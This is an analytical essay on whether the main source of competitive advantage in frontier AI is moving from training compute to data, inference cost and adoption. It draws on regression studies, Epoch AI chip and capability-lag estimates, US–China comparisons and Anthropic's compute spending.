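# Is the main source of advantage in frontier AI moving from compute to data, inference cost and adoption?

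## What counts as a source of advantage in frontier AI?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable available at a given date. In 2026 that means the newest models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A few US companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build most of them, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI follow some months behind. For about a decade, the developers with the most computing power, or compute, have tended to build the most capable models, and the industry has spent accordingly. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, reports that OpenAI's president testified the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 figure. Governments also treat chips as strategic goods, and the United States restricts sales of the best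 ones to China.

Some executives, investors and officials now doubt that this pattern will last. Models are getting cheaper to run and generate more of the data used to train their successors, and companies are competing harder to put AI to the widest use. The main source of advantage might therefore be moving from compute to data, inference cost or adoption. This claim is hard to assess as it stands because its proponents mean different things by "advantage" and have different competitions in mind.

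### How developers make and sell a model

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, describes the stages of this work. First, the developer collects and cleans text, filtering out duplicates and harmful material. In the next stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens (units of text, each roughly three quarters of an English word), and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model better at predicting the next token. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant.

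Researchers usually estimate the compute that pretraining takes with a simple product, which Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, also use:

$$C = 6 \times N \times D$$

Training compute is $C \approx 6ND$, where $C$ is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens processed. A model with 200 billion parameters that processes 15 trillion tokens needs about $1.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Compute and data are therefore not fully separate inputs, because training on more text takes more compute. The formula counts a token of spam the same as a token from a physics textbook, so people who say that data now matters more than compute mostly mean the quality of the tokens.

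In post-training, the developer makes the base model useful by training it further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts it according to a score on each attempt. The score may come from people who compare answers or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, though larger pretraining runs still help.

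Inference is running a trained model to produce output. Developers use it to answer customers' questions, but they also run a great deal of it for themselves, such as when a model attempts RL tasks or a strong model writes solutions for a training set (synthetic data). The same chip can answer a paying customer, make training data or test a researcher's idea. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that most compute spending at AI developers goes to experiments, so the size of the final training run is a poor guide to how much compute a developer needs.

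Inference for customers also brings in the revenue. Developers sell subscriptions to chat applications and charge other companies per token, often through the cloud platforms of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Most of China's leading developers instead release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes their plan as giving the model away to win adoption, then charging for integration and support.

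Bengio and colleagues name compute, algorithms and data as the drivers of progress. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year and datasets about 2.5-fold. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, has improved two to six times a year. For instance, OpenAI likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scores higher on a range of tests. People and money also count as sources of advantage. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Money pays for all the other inputs, and the amount needed keeps rising. Bengio and colleagues estimate that a frontier training run costs about $500 million in compute alone and that the next generation will cost between $1 billion and $10 billion.

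### Explaining a gap, closing it, keeping it

Someone who calls compute the main source of advantage may mean that differences in compute explain the differences between today's models, that spending a little more on compute would improve a model more than spending the same amount on anything else, or that compute is what rivals cannot buy or copy. Investors usually care about the third meaning. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

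Ash and Birch each train a model with $10^{25}$ FLOP. Ash has better data, so each of its operations improves its model as much as four of Birch's. In a regression that Mertens and colleagues fitted to 809 models, ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The log-odds are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of correct answers. At that slope, if Birch scores 50%, Ash's fourfold advantage gives it a score of about 62%.

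The two companies have the same amount of compute, so that 12-point gap comes entirely from data. But if both had only a hundredth of their compute, Ash would fall to about 25% and Birch to 17%. An input can therefore be essential without explaining any of the gap between companies, as long as they all have the same amount of it.

In real estimates too, how much an input "explains" depends on how much it varies among the models in the sample. Mertens and colleagues attribute 32% of the variation across all 809 models to training compute, but 80–90% of performance at the frontier, where compute grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period. The study also counts good datasets as part of a developer's "secret sauce", the efficiency that sets one company apart, so it cannot separate the contribution of data from that of the rest of the secret sauce.

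Birch could close the gap exactly with either four times the compute or data as good as Ash's, so it should buy whichever costs less. If the extra compute costs $300 million and the data $50 million, Birch should spend its next dollar on data, even if compute explains most of the differences across the industry. The best purchase also depends on a company's size, because on the borrowed slope every tenfold increase in compute adds the same 0.79. One additional chip is therefore worth about a tenth as much to a company that already has ten times as many.

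How long Ash keeps its lead depends on where its data came from. If it bought the data from a vendor, the lead lasts until Birch pays the same vendor. If the data are corrections made by Ash's own customers, Birch cannot buy them, though it may be able to train on the outputs of Ash's model, which is called distillation. *Why You're Wrong About AI Data* (From the New World) is sceptical of start-ups that tell investors their data will protect them, arguing that competitors' models can read any data that a company's own models can read.

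Abundant resources do not guarantee a lead. At the end of 2023 investors valued Anthropic at only $15 billion, and MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data* recalls that it was hard then to explain why such a company should beat technology giants with almost unlimited capital, compute, talent and data. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) describes Google in the second quarter of 2026 as trailing OpenAI and Anthropic despite having nearly as much AI chip capacity as Microsoft and Amazon combined, many researchers and enormous distribution. This is one commentator's judgement, based partly on an informal survey of coding tools, and the ranking changes from quarter to quarter. His stronger example is Elon Musk's xAI, which built a giant data centre in record time, could not make use of it, and handed it over to Anthropic.

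Compute is a much stronger barrier between American and Chinese companies than among American ones. American companies can get compute if they can pay for it and put it to use, so a lead in compute doesn't protect a company for long unless it keeps bringing in money and customers. Export controls largely prevent Chinese companies from legally obtaining the best chips, however much they can pay.

### Best model, biggest market, strongest country

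People also conflate different contests. One is over who has the most capable model. Researchers measure this by test scores and the capability lag, the number of months a follower takes to match the leader's earlier score. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, the technology writer Dan Wang puts the American lead over China at six to nine months and American compute capacity at roughly seven times China's.

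Market share depends on whether one counts tokens or money. Open-weight models now account for more than a third of the AI tokens that enterprises use, up from 23% a year earlier, according to a September 2026 survey of 200 companies cited in Bloomberg Opinion's *Anthropics IPO Dreams May Be Eclipsed By the Cloud* (2026). Because those models are cheap, their share of spending is probably much smaller. David Sacks, as White House AI adviser, also applied market share to competition between countries, saying that if 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, "that's winning."

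National power is broader than either. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre list five races between the US and China: innovation, national security, the domestic economy, the world's technology infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety that both sides should want to avoid. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a Foreign Affairs essay carried by QOSHE, Kahl further argues that an edge in one area does not automatically produce an edge in the others. He suggests that US firms could keep the most advanced services while Chinese firms spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology around the world and build AI into machines and factories.

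Ukraine is the clearest example of a country gaining an advantage from using AI without having a frontier developer. AI guidance has raised the success rate of its drone strikes under Russian jamming from as low as 20% to as high as 80%, according to CEPA's *Who is winning the AI race*.

The American and Chinese governments seem to be pursuing different sources of advantage. Analysts at JPMorganChase describe an American strategy that concentrates on frontier capability and a Chinese one that focuses increasingly on deployment. If only compute and the most advanced model mattered, the United States would hold the decisive advantage, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, but Chinese policymakers put more weight on efficiency, adoption and robots. Their strategy is partly a choice and partly a response to China's shortage of chips, which gives it reason to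 compete in areas that need fewer of them. Wang used to think that China's strengths would win in the long run, but his view has shifted because the compute gap keeps widening and the Chinese economy is weak.

### The positions

Epoch AI holds that compute remains decisive at the frontier. Developers with a tenth of the compute can invent new methods, copy published ones and train on stronger models' outputs (distillation). But rivals with more compute can do much of this too, and a method that both sides use leaves the tenfold gap unchanged. Epoch AI grants that distillation favours the side with less compute and probably narrows the gap several-fold.

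Data may give a company an advantage on a single task or in general capability. Aspiring for Intelligence's *Own the Data Loop* describes a company that trains a small model on its own data until it beats a frontier model at that company's task. The small model is cheap to run, so the company can use it more, which produces corrections and unusual cases for the next round of training. For general capability, MBI Deep Dives' *Rethinking the Data Moat* suggests that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may be better data, and when models write that data, the developer has to pay for the inference.

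The remaining view is that cost and adoption determine who has the advantage. Bloomberg Opinion sees power passing from the companies that build models to the cloud providers that distribute them, which earn money whether a customer picks Claude or a cheap Chinese model. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, says in The Irish Times' *AI boom could falter without wider adoption, Microsoft chief Satya Nadella warns* (2026) that firms will get ahead by how they combine many models with their own data. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, quoted in Telecomlive's *Alibaba chairman Joe Tsai says*, measures success by speed of deployment rather than model strength. Microsoft rents out computing to users of many models and Alibaba gives its models away, so each man's claim suits his business, which is a reason to check it but not to dismiss it.

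### From cheap inference to a stronger country

The case for a shift rests on a chain of claims about cause and effect:

1. The price of inference falls, so a fixed budget buys more model output.
2. Developers turn part of that output into training data good enough to replace much of what people write.
3. Rivals train on the leader's outputs as well, and catch up without the leader's compute.
4. Once models are nearly equal, the developer with the most users collects the money and the usage data to build a better one.
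5. A country whose firms and armed forces take up AI fastest gains more power than the country with the best model.

Any of these claims could be true while another is false, and some undermine others. If rivals can cheaply copy a leader's model through its outputs, they can also copy the improvements that came from its larger user base, so the lead from wide adoption would soon disappear. Generated data may not be an advantage separate from compute, because a developer with ten times the chips can generate ten times the data. Cheaper inference helps both the developer with more chips and the one with fewer.

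The same low cost could favour the side with more chips. Developers already use their best models to speed up their research, and those with the most compute can run the most copies. Epoch AI thinks the effect is small so far but expects it to grow within a few years, which could widen the gap in capability even if the gap in compute stayed the same.

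## How much of today's lead does compute explain?

The best statistical case for compute comes from Mertens and colleagues, the MIT team whose 809-model regression gave Ash and Birch their slope. They studied language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out why some score higher than others. A model can score well because it had more training compute, because the whole field's methods improved, because its developer has better methods than others, or because of something specific to that model.

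### The regression

Each of those causes has a term in the equation:

$$\ln\frac{y_i}{1-y_i} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c_i + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is model $i$'s score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for lucky guesses, and $c_i$ is its training compute from the $6ND$ formula. The coefficient $\beta_c$ is the rise in log-odds when compute grows tenfold, and $\beta_0$ is a constant. The term $\delta_t$ is the advantage of models from a later period over those from the first year of the sample, and is meant to capture progress that every developer shares. The term $\nu_j$ is company $j$'s advantage over small developers, with a separate value for each of ten major companies. The residual $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that made model $i$ better or worse.

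A model that scores 60% has odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and log-odds of 0.41. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, which raises the log-odds to 1.20 and the score to about 77%. Another tenfold increase raises the score to 88% and a third to 94%, so each step takes ten times as much compute as the last and adds fewer points.

The same slope converts every other advantage into compute. A gain of $\delta$ in log-odds is worth as much as multiplying compute by

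$$M = 10^{\delta/\beta_c}$$

Models from the last period, which began in mid-2024, have a $\delta$ of 0.69. Since $10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$, a developer in early 2023 needed about 7.5 times as much compute for the same score. For companies, the factor is 2.3 for DeepSeek and about 60 for Microsoft, and the largest factors occur among smaller models. The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are nearly as large as the estimates, so the regression can't establish whether the companies that matter most at the frontier have any efficiency advantage of their own.

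Skill and shared progress matter most for small, low-compute models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, from a Google model at $10^{23.1}$ FLOP to an Nvidia model at $10^{21.4}$. Part of that drop may come from how the team counts compute. It treats "teacher" models, whose outputs help train smaller ones, as part of a company's secret sauce, so the small model's total leaves out the teacher's compute.

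### Where the 80–90% comes from

The claim that compute accounts for 80–90% of frontier performance rests on two models. Mertens and colleagues broke down the scores of the best models in their first and last periods. Compute's share was 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

The change between the two models is easier to interpret. The log-odds rose by 2.5. Extra compute accounts for +2.9, shared progress for +0.7 and the difference between the two companies for +0.3, while GPT-4.5's own residual subtracts 1.3. On these figures, extra compute alone more than explains the improvement, and GPT-4.5 did worse than expected for its compute, judging by OpenAI's other models.

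OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. The figure of $10^{27.6}$ FLOP is an estimate from the website LifeArchitect, and is about eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model from xAI. If the LifeArchitect figure is ten times too high, compute's contribution drops from 2.9 to 2.1 with the same slope, and GPT-4.5's residual shrinks from −1.3 to −0.5.

Llama 2 70B is also an odd starting point. GPT-4 came out four months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 26 times as much compute and scores it much higher on its own index. GPT-4 is evidently missing from the first period of the sample, since Llama 2 is the best model there. Frontier compute grew about 190-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, far less than the 5,000-fold growth measured from Llama 2.

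Mertens and colleagues reran the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates. DeepSeek V3 then became the top model, and compute still contributed the most, 1.5 in log-odds compared with 0.7 for shared progress. But they put DeepSeek V3 at $10^{25.8}$ FLOP, about 19 times Epoch AI's estimate. The likely reason is that they seem to have put all 671 billion of the model's parameters into the formula, although its mixture-of-experts design uses only about 37 billion for any one token. That would make DeepSeek look less efficient than it is.

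Compute also seems to improve scores less among the top models. Among the 61 larger models from major developers, the slope fell from 0.79 to 0.47. At that slope, ten times the compute would raise a score of 60% to about 71%. The 5,000-fold increase in compute would then account for roughly two thirds of the improvement, and shared progress would be equivalent to about 50 times more compute. I wouldn't rely heavily on a sample of 61 models, but they are the ones most like today's frontier models.

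The data also stop in March 2025, before most of the models now in use were released. Nearly all the results come from one multiple-choice benchmark, although a check on MATH Level 5, a mathematics test, gave compute a similar share of frontier performance (73–75%). The formula counts the tokens a model was trained on, which leaves out the compute used for reinforcement learning. Mertens and colleagues therefore excluded ten "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Including them reduced the estimated contribution of compute to frontier progress, but compute was still the largest factor.

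The study is most convincing about why 2025 models beat 2023 models, since by any of these estimates compute grew enormously between the two years. But a lead is a difference between developers at the same date, when their compute differs much less.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database, updated in November 2026, that uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips end up. According to a summary of its results in the investment newsletter Banyan Hill, the United States received about 72% of the world's new AI computing power between 2022 and June 2026, and China less than 10%. The American share was 60–63% each year from 2022 to 2024, and rose to about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip had at most a little over half the computing power of the world average.

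China's share is even smaller when chips are counted by owner instead of location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. An older count, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had 75% and China 15% of the performance in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers. All such figures for China are uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also uses Epoch AI's data, treats its figures for China as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems.

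Researchers usually express these totals in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. xAI's Colossus, the largest system in the world in March 2025, already had 200,000 AI chips and drew 300 megawatts.

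Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to close this gap soon. AI chips depend on fast, high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of it as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Nvidia would therefore produce about 100 times as much computing power in total. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the memory, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

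National compute totals are only a rough guide to how much a particular developer can use, because the top labs don't use much of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI measures the capability lag with its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scores 126 and GPT-5 scores 150. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available, finds the last date on which no existing model scored higher, and counts the days since then.

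Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, on 20 April 2026. The best score in the world had been about 150 until Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 on 18 November 2025. The lag on the day of Kimi's release was therefore 154 days, or about five months. The lag grows by a day each day until another open-weight model comes out with a higher score.

The scores have wide error margins, so Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on resampled data. It treats an open-weight model as level with an earlier leader if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule can greatly shorten the lag. If it put Kimi K2.6 level with everything before Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, the lag in April would be only 75 days.

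On that lenient rule, the average lag was four months from 1 January to 28 May 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025. If the open model had to score higher, the 2026 lag was six months. The average gap in 2026 was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14. The longest gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. This estimate counts two models as equal if they are within one point of each other. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the difference between this seven-month lag and the four-month lag for open-weight models probably has more to do with the one-point rule and the dates covered than with China. No Chinese model passed OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, until Moonshot's Kimi K2.5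 did in January 2026.

The true lags are probably longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The leading American labs also do not release all of their best models.

### More compute, weaker model

Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, set beside its index scores, include several cases in which the developer with more compute did worse.

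| Model | Developer | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | $5.0 \times 10^{26}$ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | $6.6 \times 10^{25}$ | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | January 2026 | $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ | 148.2 |

GPT-5 beat Grok 4 with about an eighth of the compute, and Kimi K2.5 narrowly beat Grok 4 with about a ninetieth. Epoch AI labels the compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, but only a very large error would reverse the comparison with Kimi. GPT-5 also beat OpenAI's own GPT-4.5 with less compute.

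Meta was one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips, but this did not give it a leading model in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that neither of the Llama 4 models it released that month took more than $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Llama 4 Maverick scored 132.7, while DeepSeek's updated V3, from the month before, scored 136.5. The smaller Llama 4 Scout took nearly twice as much compute as Maverick but scored three points lower. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1, about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier.

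Mertens and colleagues also found that efficiency varied widely between models from the same company. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency performed as well as a model at the 10th percentile would have with 41 times as much compute. That difference is about 1.3 in log-odds, compared with 0.79 for a tenfold increase in compute.

Suppose two developers are equally skilled on average, and the efficiency of each new model varies along a bell curve with this spread. By a rough calculation, the developer with twice the compute would still end up with the weaker model about 37% of the time. That falls to 13% with ten times the compute and about 1% with a hundred times. The real figures for flagship models are probably lower, because the sample includes many fine-tuned variants of the same base models and companies choose their best work to release. Still,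 compute is a poor predictor of who leads among American companies with similar resources, and a much better one when the gap is tenfold or more.

Chinese developers do better than that calculation would suggest. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later, with about an eleventh of the compute. Making up an elevenfold shortfall in compute would take 16 months even if algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, the fastest gain that Bengio and colleagues report. Distillation from stronger models may account for some of the difference.

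### Can developers with less compute catch up?

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, approach this question with a formal model. Their team overlaps with that of Mertens and colleagues. Two developers start with the same compute, $C_0$. One spends the same amount on training every year, and the other increases its spending exponentially. Both benefit from cheaper hardware, which multiplies effective compute by $g_h$ each year, and from better algorithms and data, which multiply it by $g_a$. Only the second also has the growth in spending, $g_i$. Performance on some metric is a function $P$ of effective compute, and the fixed-budget developer catches up in the long run if

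$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\left[P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0)\right] = 0, \qquad a = g_h g_a, \quad b = g_h g_a g_i$$

Fogelson and colleagues call a metric "meek" if the gap between two developers closes over time for every pair of compute growth rates, and "mighty" if it does not. Any metric with a ceiling is meek, because both developers approach the same ceiling and the slower one gets there later. Without a ceiling, and provided the metric's growth is reasonably regular, the gap closes only if the metric grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which few useful measures do. This is because, under exponential growth, the logarithms of the two developers' compute settle into a fixed ratio, so their values of $\log\log C$ settle into a constant difference.

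The paper puts $g_h$ at 1.36, $g_a$ at 2.8 and $g_i$ at 3.0, so effective compute grows 3.8-fold a year with the fixed budget and 11.4-fold with the growing one. With the 0.79 slope from Mertens and colleagues, two developers starting at 60% would progress as follows.

| Years | Growing budget | Fixed budget | Gap in points | Fixed-budget errors per error by the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 70% | 7 | 1.3 |
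| 2 | 89% | 79% | 10 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 95% | 86% | 9 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 99.0% | 93.7% | 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.3% | 0.7 | 43 |

The gap in scores rises for about two years and then almost disappears, but the gap in errors keeps growing. Which gap matters depends on the task. When every step of a long task must succeed, the length of task a model can finish is roughly inversely proportional to its error rate, so 43 times fewer errors means tasks about 43 times longer. On a short question, nobody would notice the difference. Chess already shows the same pattern. The strongest engines keep improving with more compute, but any cheap smartphone can beat the world champion.

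Export controls can likewise preserve a lead indefinitely on tasks without a ceiling, but on tasks with one they only delay China, provided its hardware and algorithms keep improving. Fogelson and colleagues also point out that some rewards, such as a contract for the best-performing model, go to whoever is ahead, however small the margin. A leader can keep winning those even after the scores have nearly converged.

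In the model, on a metric without a ceiling, the fixed-budget developer follows the leader's path at about 55% of its speed, so it falls behind by another five months or so each year. A developer level with GPT-4 in March 2023 would have been about 17 months behind by spring 2026, but the measured lag of open-weight models was four to six months.

Growth in the followers' budgets seems too small to be the main explanation. Epoch AI's estimates for leading open-weight models rise from $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 to $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ for Kimi K2.5 thirteen months later, a 1.8-fold increase. Cheaper hardware alone would have increased the compute a fixed budget could buy about 1.4-fold. The more likely problem is the assumption that both sides get the same gains from algorithms and data. Fogelson and colleagues worry that leaders will keep their discoveries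 secret, which would slow the followers down. But so far the followers seem to have improved faster than the assumed shared rate, by copying published methods, finding their own and learning from the leaders' outputs.

The assumption about the leader is also doubtful. Fogelson and colleagues assume that frontier training compute grows about 4.1-fold a year, which would have meant a 30-fold increase between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Epoch AI's estimates imply an increase of only about threefold. OpenAI's total computing power grew much faster, so most of the added compute went to uses other than its flagship model's training run.

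## Does compute matter less when more of it goes to inference?

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, OpenAI put most of its added compute into uses other than its flagship training run, which makes the size of that run a weaker advantage. But much of the rest is inference, which also needs chips, so the developer with the most compute may keep its advantage.

### From one big run to many uses

Until about 2023, developers improved their models mainly by pretraining them on more text. They then began putting more compute into RL that trains a model to write out its reasoning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who dates this change to 2024.

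RL of this kind consists largely of inference. The model attempts each problem many times and may write thousands of tokens per attempt. Writing the attempts usually takes longer than updating the parameters, because the model produces one token at a time while the update processes all of an attempt's tokens at once. The finished model also uses more compute to serve each customer, since it has learned to reason at length before answering.

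Experiments were a large expense even before RL grew. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, but only about $500 million on the final training runs of models it released, such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The 10% share is approximate because Epoch AI took the total from press reports and estimated the cost of the final runs itself. The share may also have changed, since the estimate is for two years ago and OpenAI's spending has grown a lot since then.

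Suppose Birch has one unit of compute and Ash has ten. Ash uses a tenth of its compute for its final training run, as OpenAI did, and Birch uses half. Ash's run is only twice the size of Birch's. Given the 0.79 slope from Mertens and colleagues, Ash would score 56% on a test where Birch scored 50%. If both used the same share, Ash would score 69%.

Birch has removed most of Ash's advantage in the training run. But it has only half a unit left for everything else, while Ash has nine. Ash can therefore run 18 times as many experiments, RL attempts and customer requests.

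Birch's plan would work better if it could copy what Ash learned from its experiments. Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns what works could reproduce a result for a fraction of the original cost. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) together spent less than a tenth as much on compute as Anthropic in 2025. Yet Epoch AI found that both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying has not freed them from the cost of research. Copying also takes time, because even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

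### How Anthropic divides its compute

The best recent figures come from the prospectus, or S-1, that Anthropic published in October 2026 for its stock-market listing. The table combines these figures with calculations from Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | Anthropic's filing |
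| Serving paying customers (cost of revenue) | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | Anthropic's filing |
| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | Tom's Hardware's estimate |
| Paying customers' share of compute, at most | 44% | 27% | Apparently Tom's Hardware's division of the filing's figures |

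The percentages are upper limits, presumably because cost of revenue can include expenses other than compute. Anthropic's spending on compute for paying customers more than doubled in a year, but its share of the total fell because all other compute spending grew fivefold. Serving customers has therefore not displaced development. At least 66% of the compute still went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude, but the estimate doesn't separate these, so it is unclear how much of that compute was inference.

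Anthropic says in the filing that it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute." A company about to sell shares has reason to describe demand as strong, but Anthropic does pay higher prices to rent extra capacity at short notice when demand exceeds what it has under contract. However, it treats its chips as one shared pool, so it could have served more customers by taking chips away from research. The 27% therefore reflects Anthropic's priorities as well as its shortage.

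The shortage cost Anthropic more in the third quarter. Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November, and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports compute and infrastructure costs of $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year. Subtracting the first half leaves about $9.9 billion for July to September, up from $5.6 billion for April to June, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

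Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5.0 billion, about half of the third-quarter bill, went on short-term compute. Anthropic says short-term compute costs significantly more than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, so its usable compute probably grew more slowly than its spending. The 27% covers only the first half of the year, and the split may have changed since.

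Even a rich American company can't turn money into compute immediately. Anthropic links its rising revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of that capacity and also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic warns investors that these suppliers could put their own needs first.

### Does longer reasoning stay expensive?

Developers can improve a reasoning model with more RL during training or with inference scaling, which means letting the model write more tokens for each answer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares the two using OpenAI's charts for o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

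Each tenfold increase in RL compute therefore added about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. If $R$ is the increase in RL compute and $I$ is the increase in inference compute that gives the same gain, then roughly

$$I = \sqrt{R}$$

A tenfold increase in RL compute improves performance about as much as using three times as many tokens per answer, and a 10,000-fold increase improves it as much as using 100 times as many. Later models fit this pattern. OpenAI's o3 was trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1 and reached the same scores with about a third of the tokens.

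At first, developers could still scale up RL with little extra compute because they started with so little of it. If RL takes 1% as much compute as pretraining, ten times more of it raises total training compute from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pretraining compute, an increase of about 9%. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pretraining compute, a 5.5-fold increase for the same gain. A chart that xAI presented with Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that the company was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

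The jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Ord draws on earlier estimates that a gain as large as one of these jumps would take about 1,000 times more inference or, by his formula, a million times more RL compute. He concludes that developers can afford perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from RL and will then have to rely on longer reasoning. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for longer reasoning with every answer. In one comparison of Anthropic's models, most of the gain from reasoning came from writing about 30 times as many tokens.

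Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that gains from RL come largely through longer outputs, but disputes that those gains stay expensive. It estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year, because smaller models learn to match larger ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips and the software that runs the models improve. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

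In April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. By December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year, which is the bottom of Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI also warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained on the outputs of larger ones do especially well on them. There may also be a minimum size below which a model can't do demanding work.

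Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because Ord describes the cost of the best performance available and Epoch AI describes the cost of performance that used to be the best. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found evidence for both in a large collection of benchmark prices. Much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models, while the price of any given score fell very quickly.

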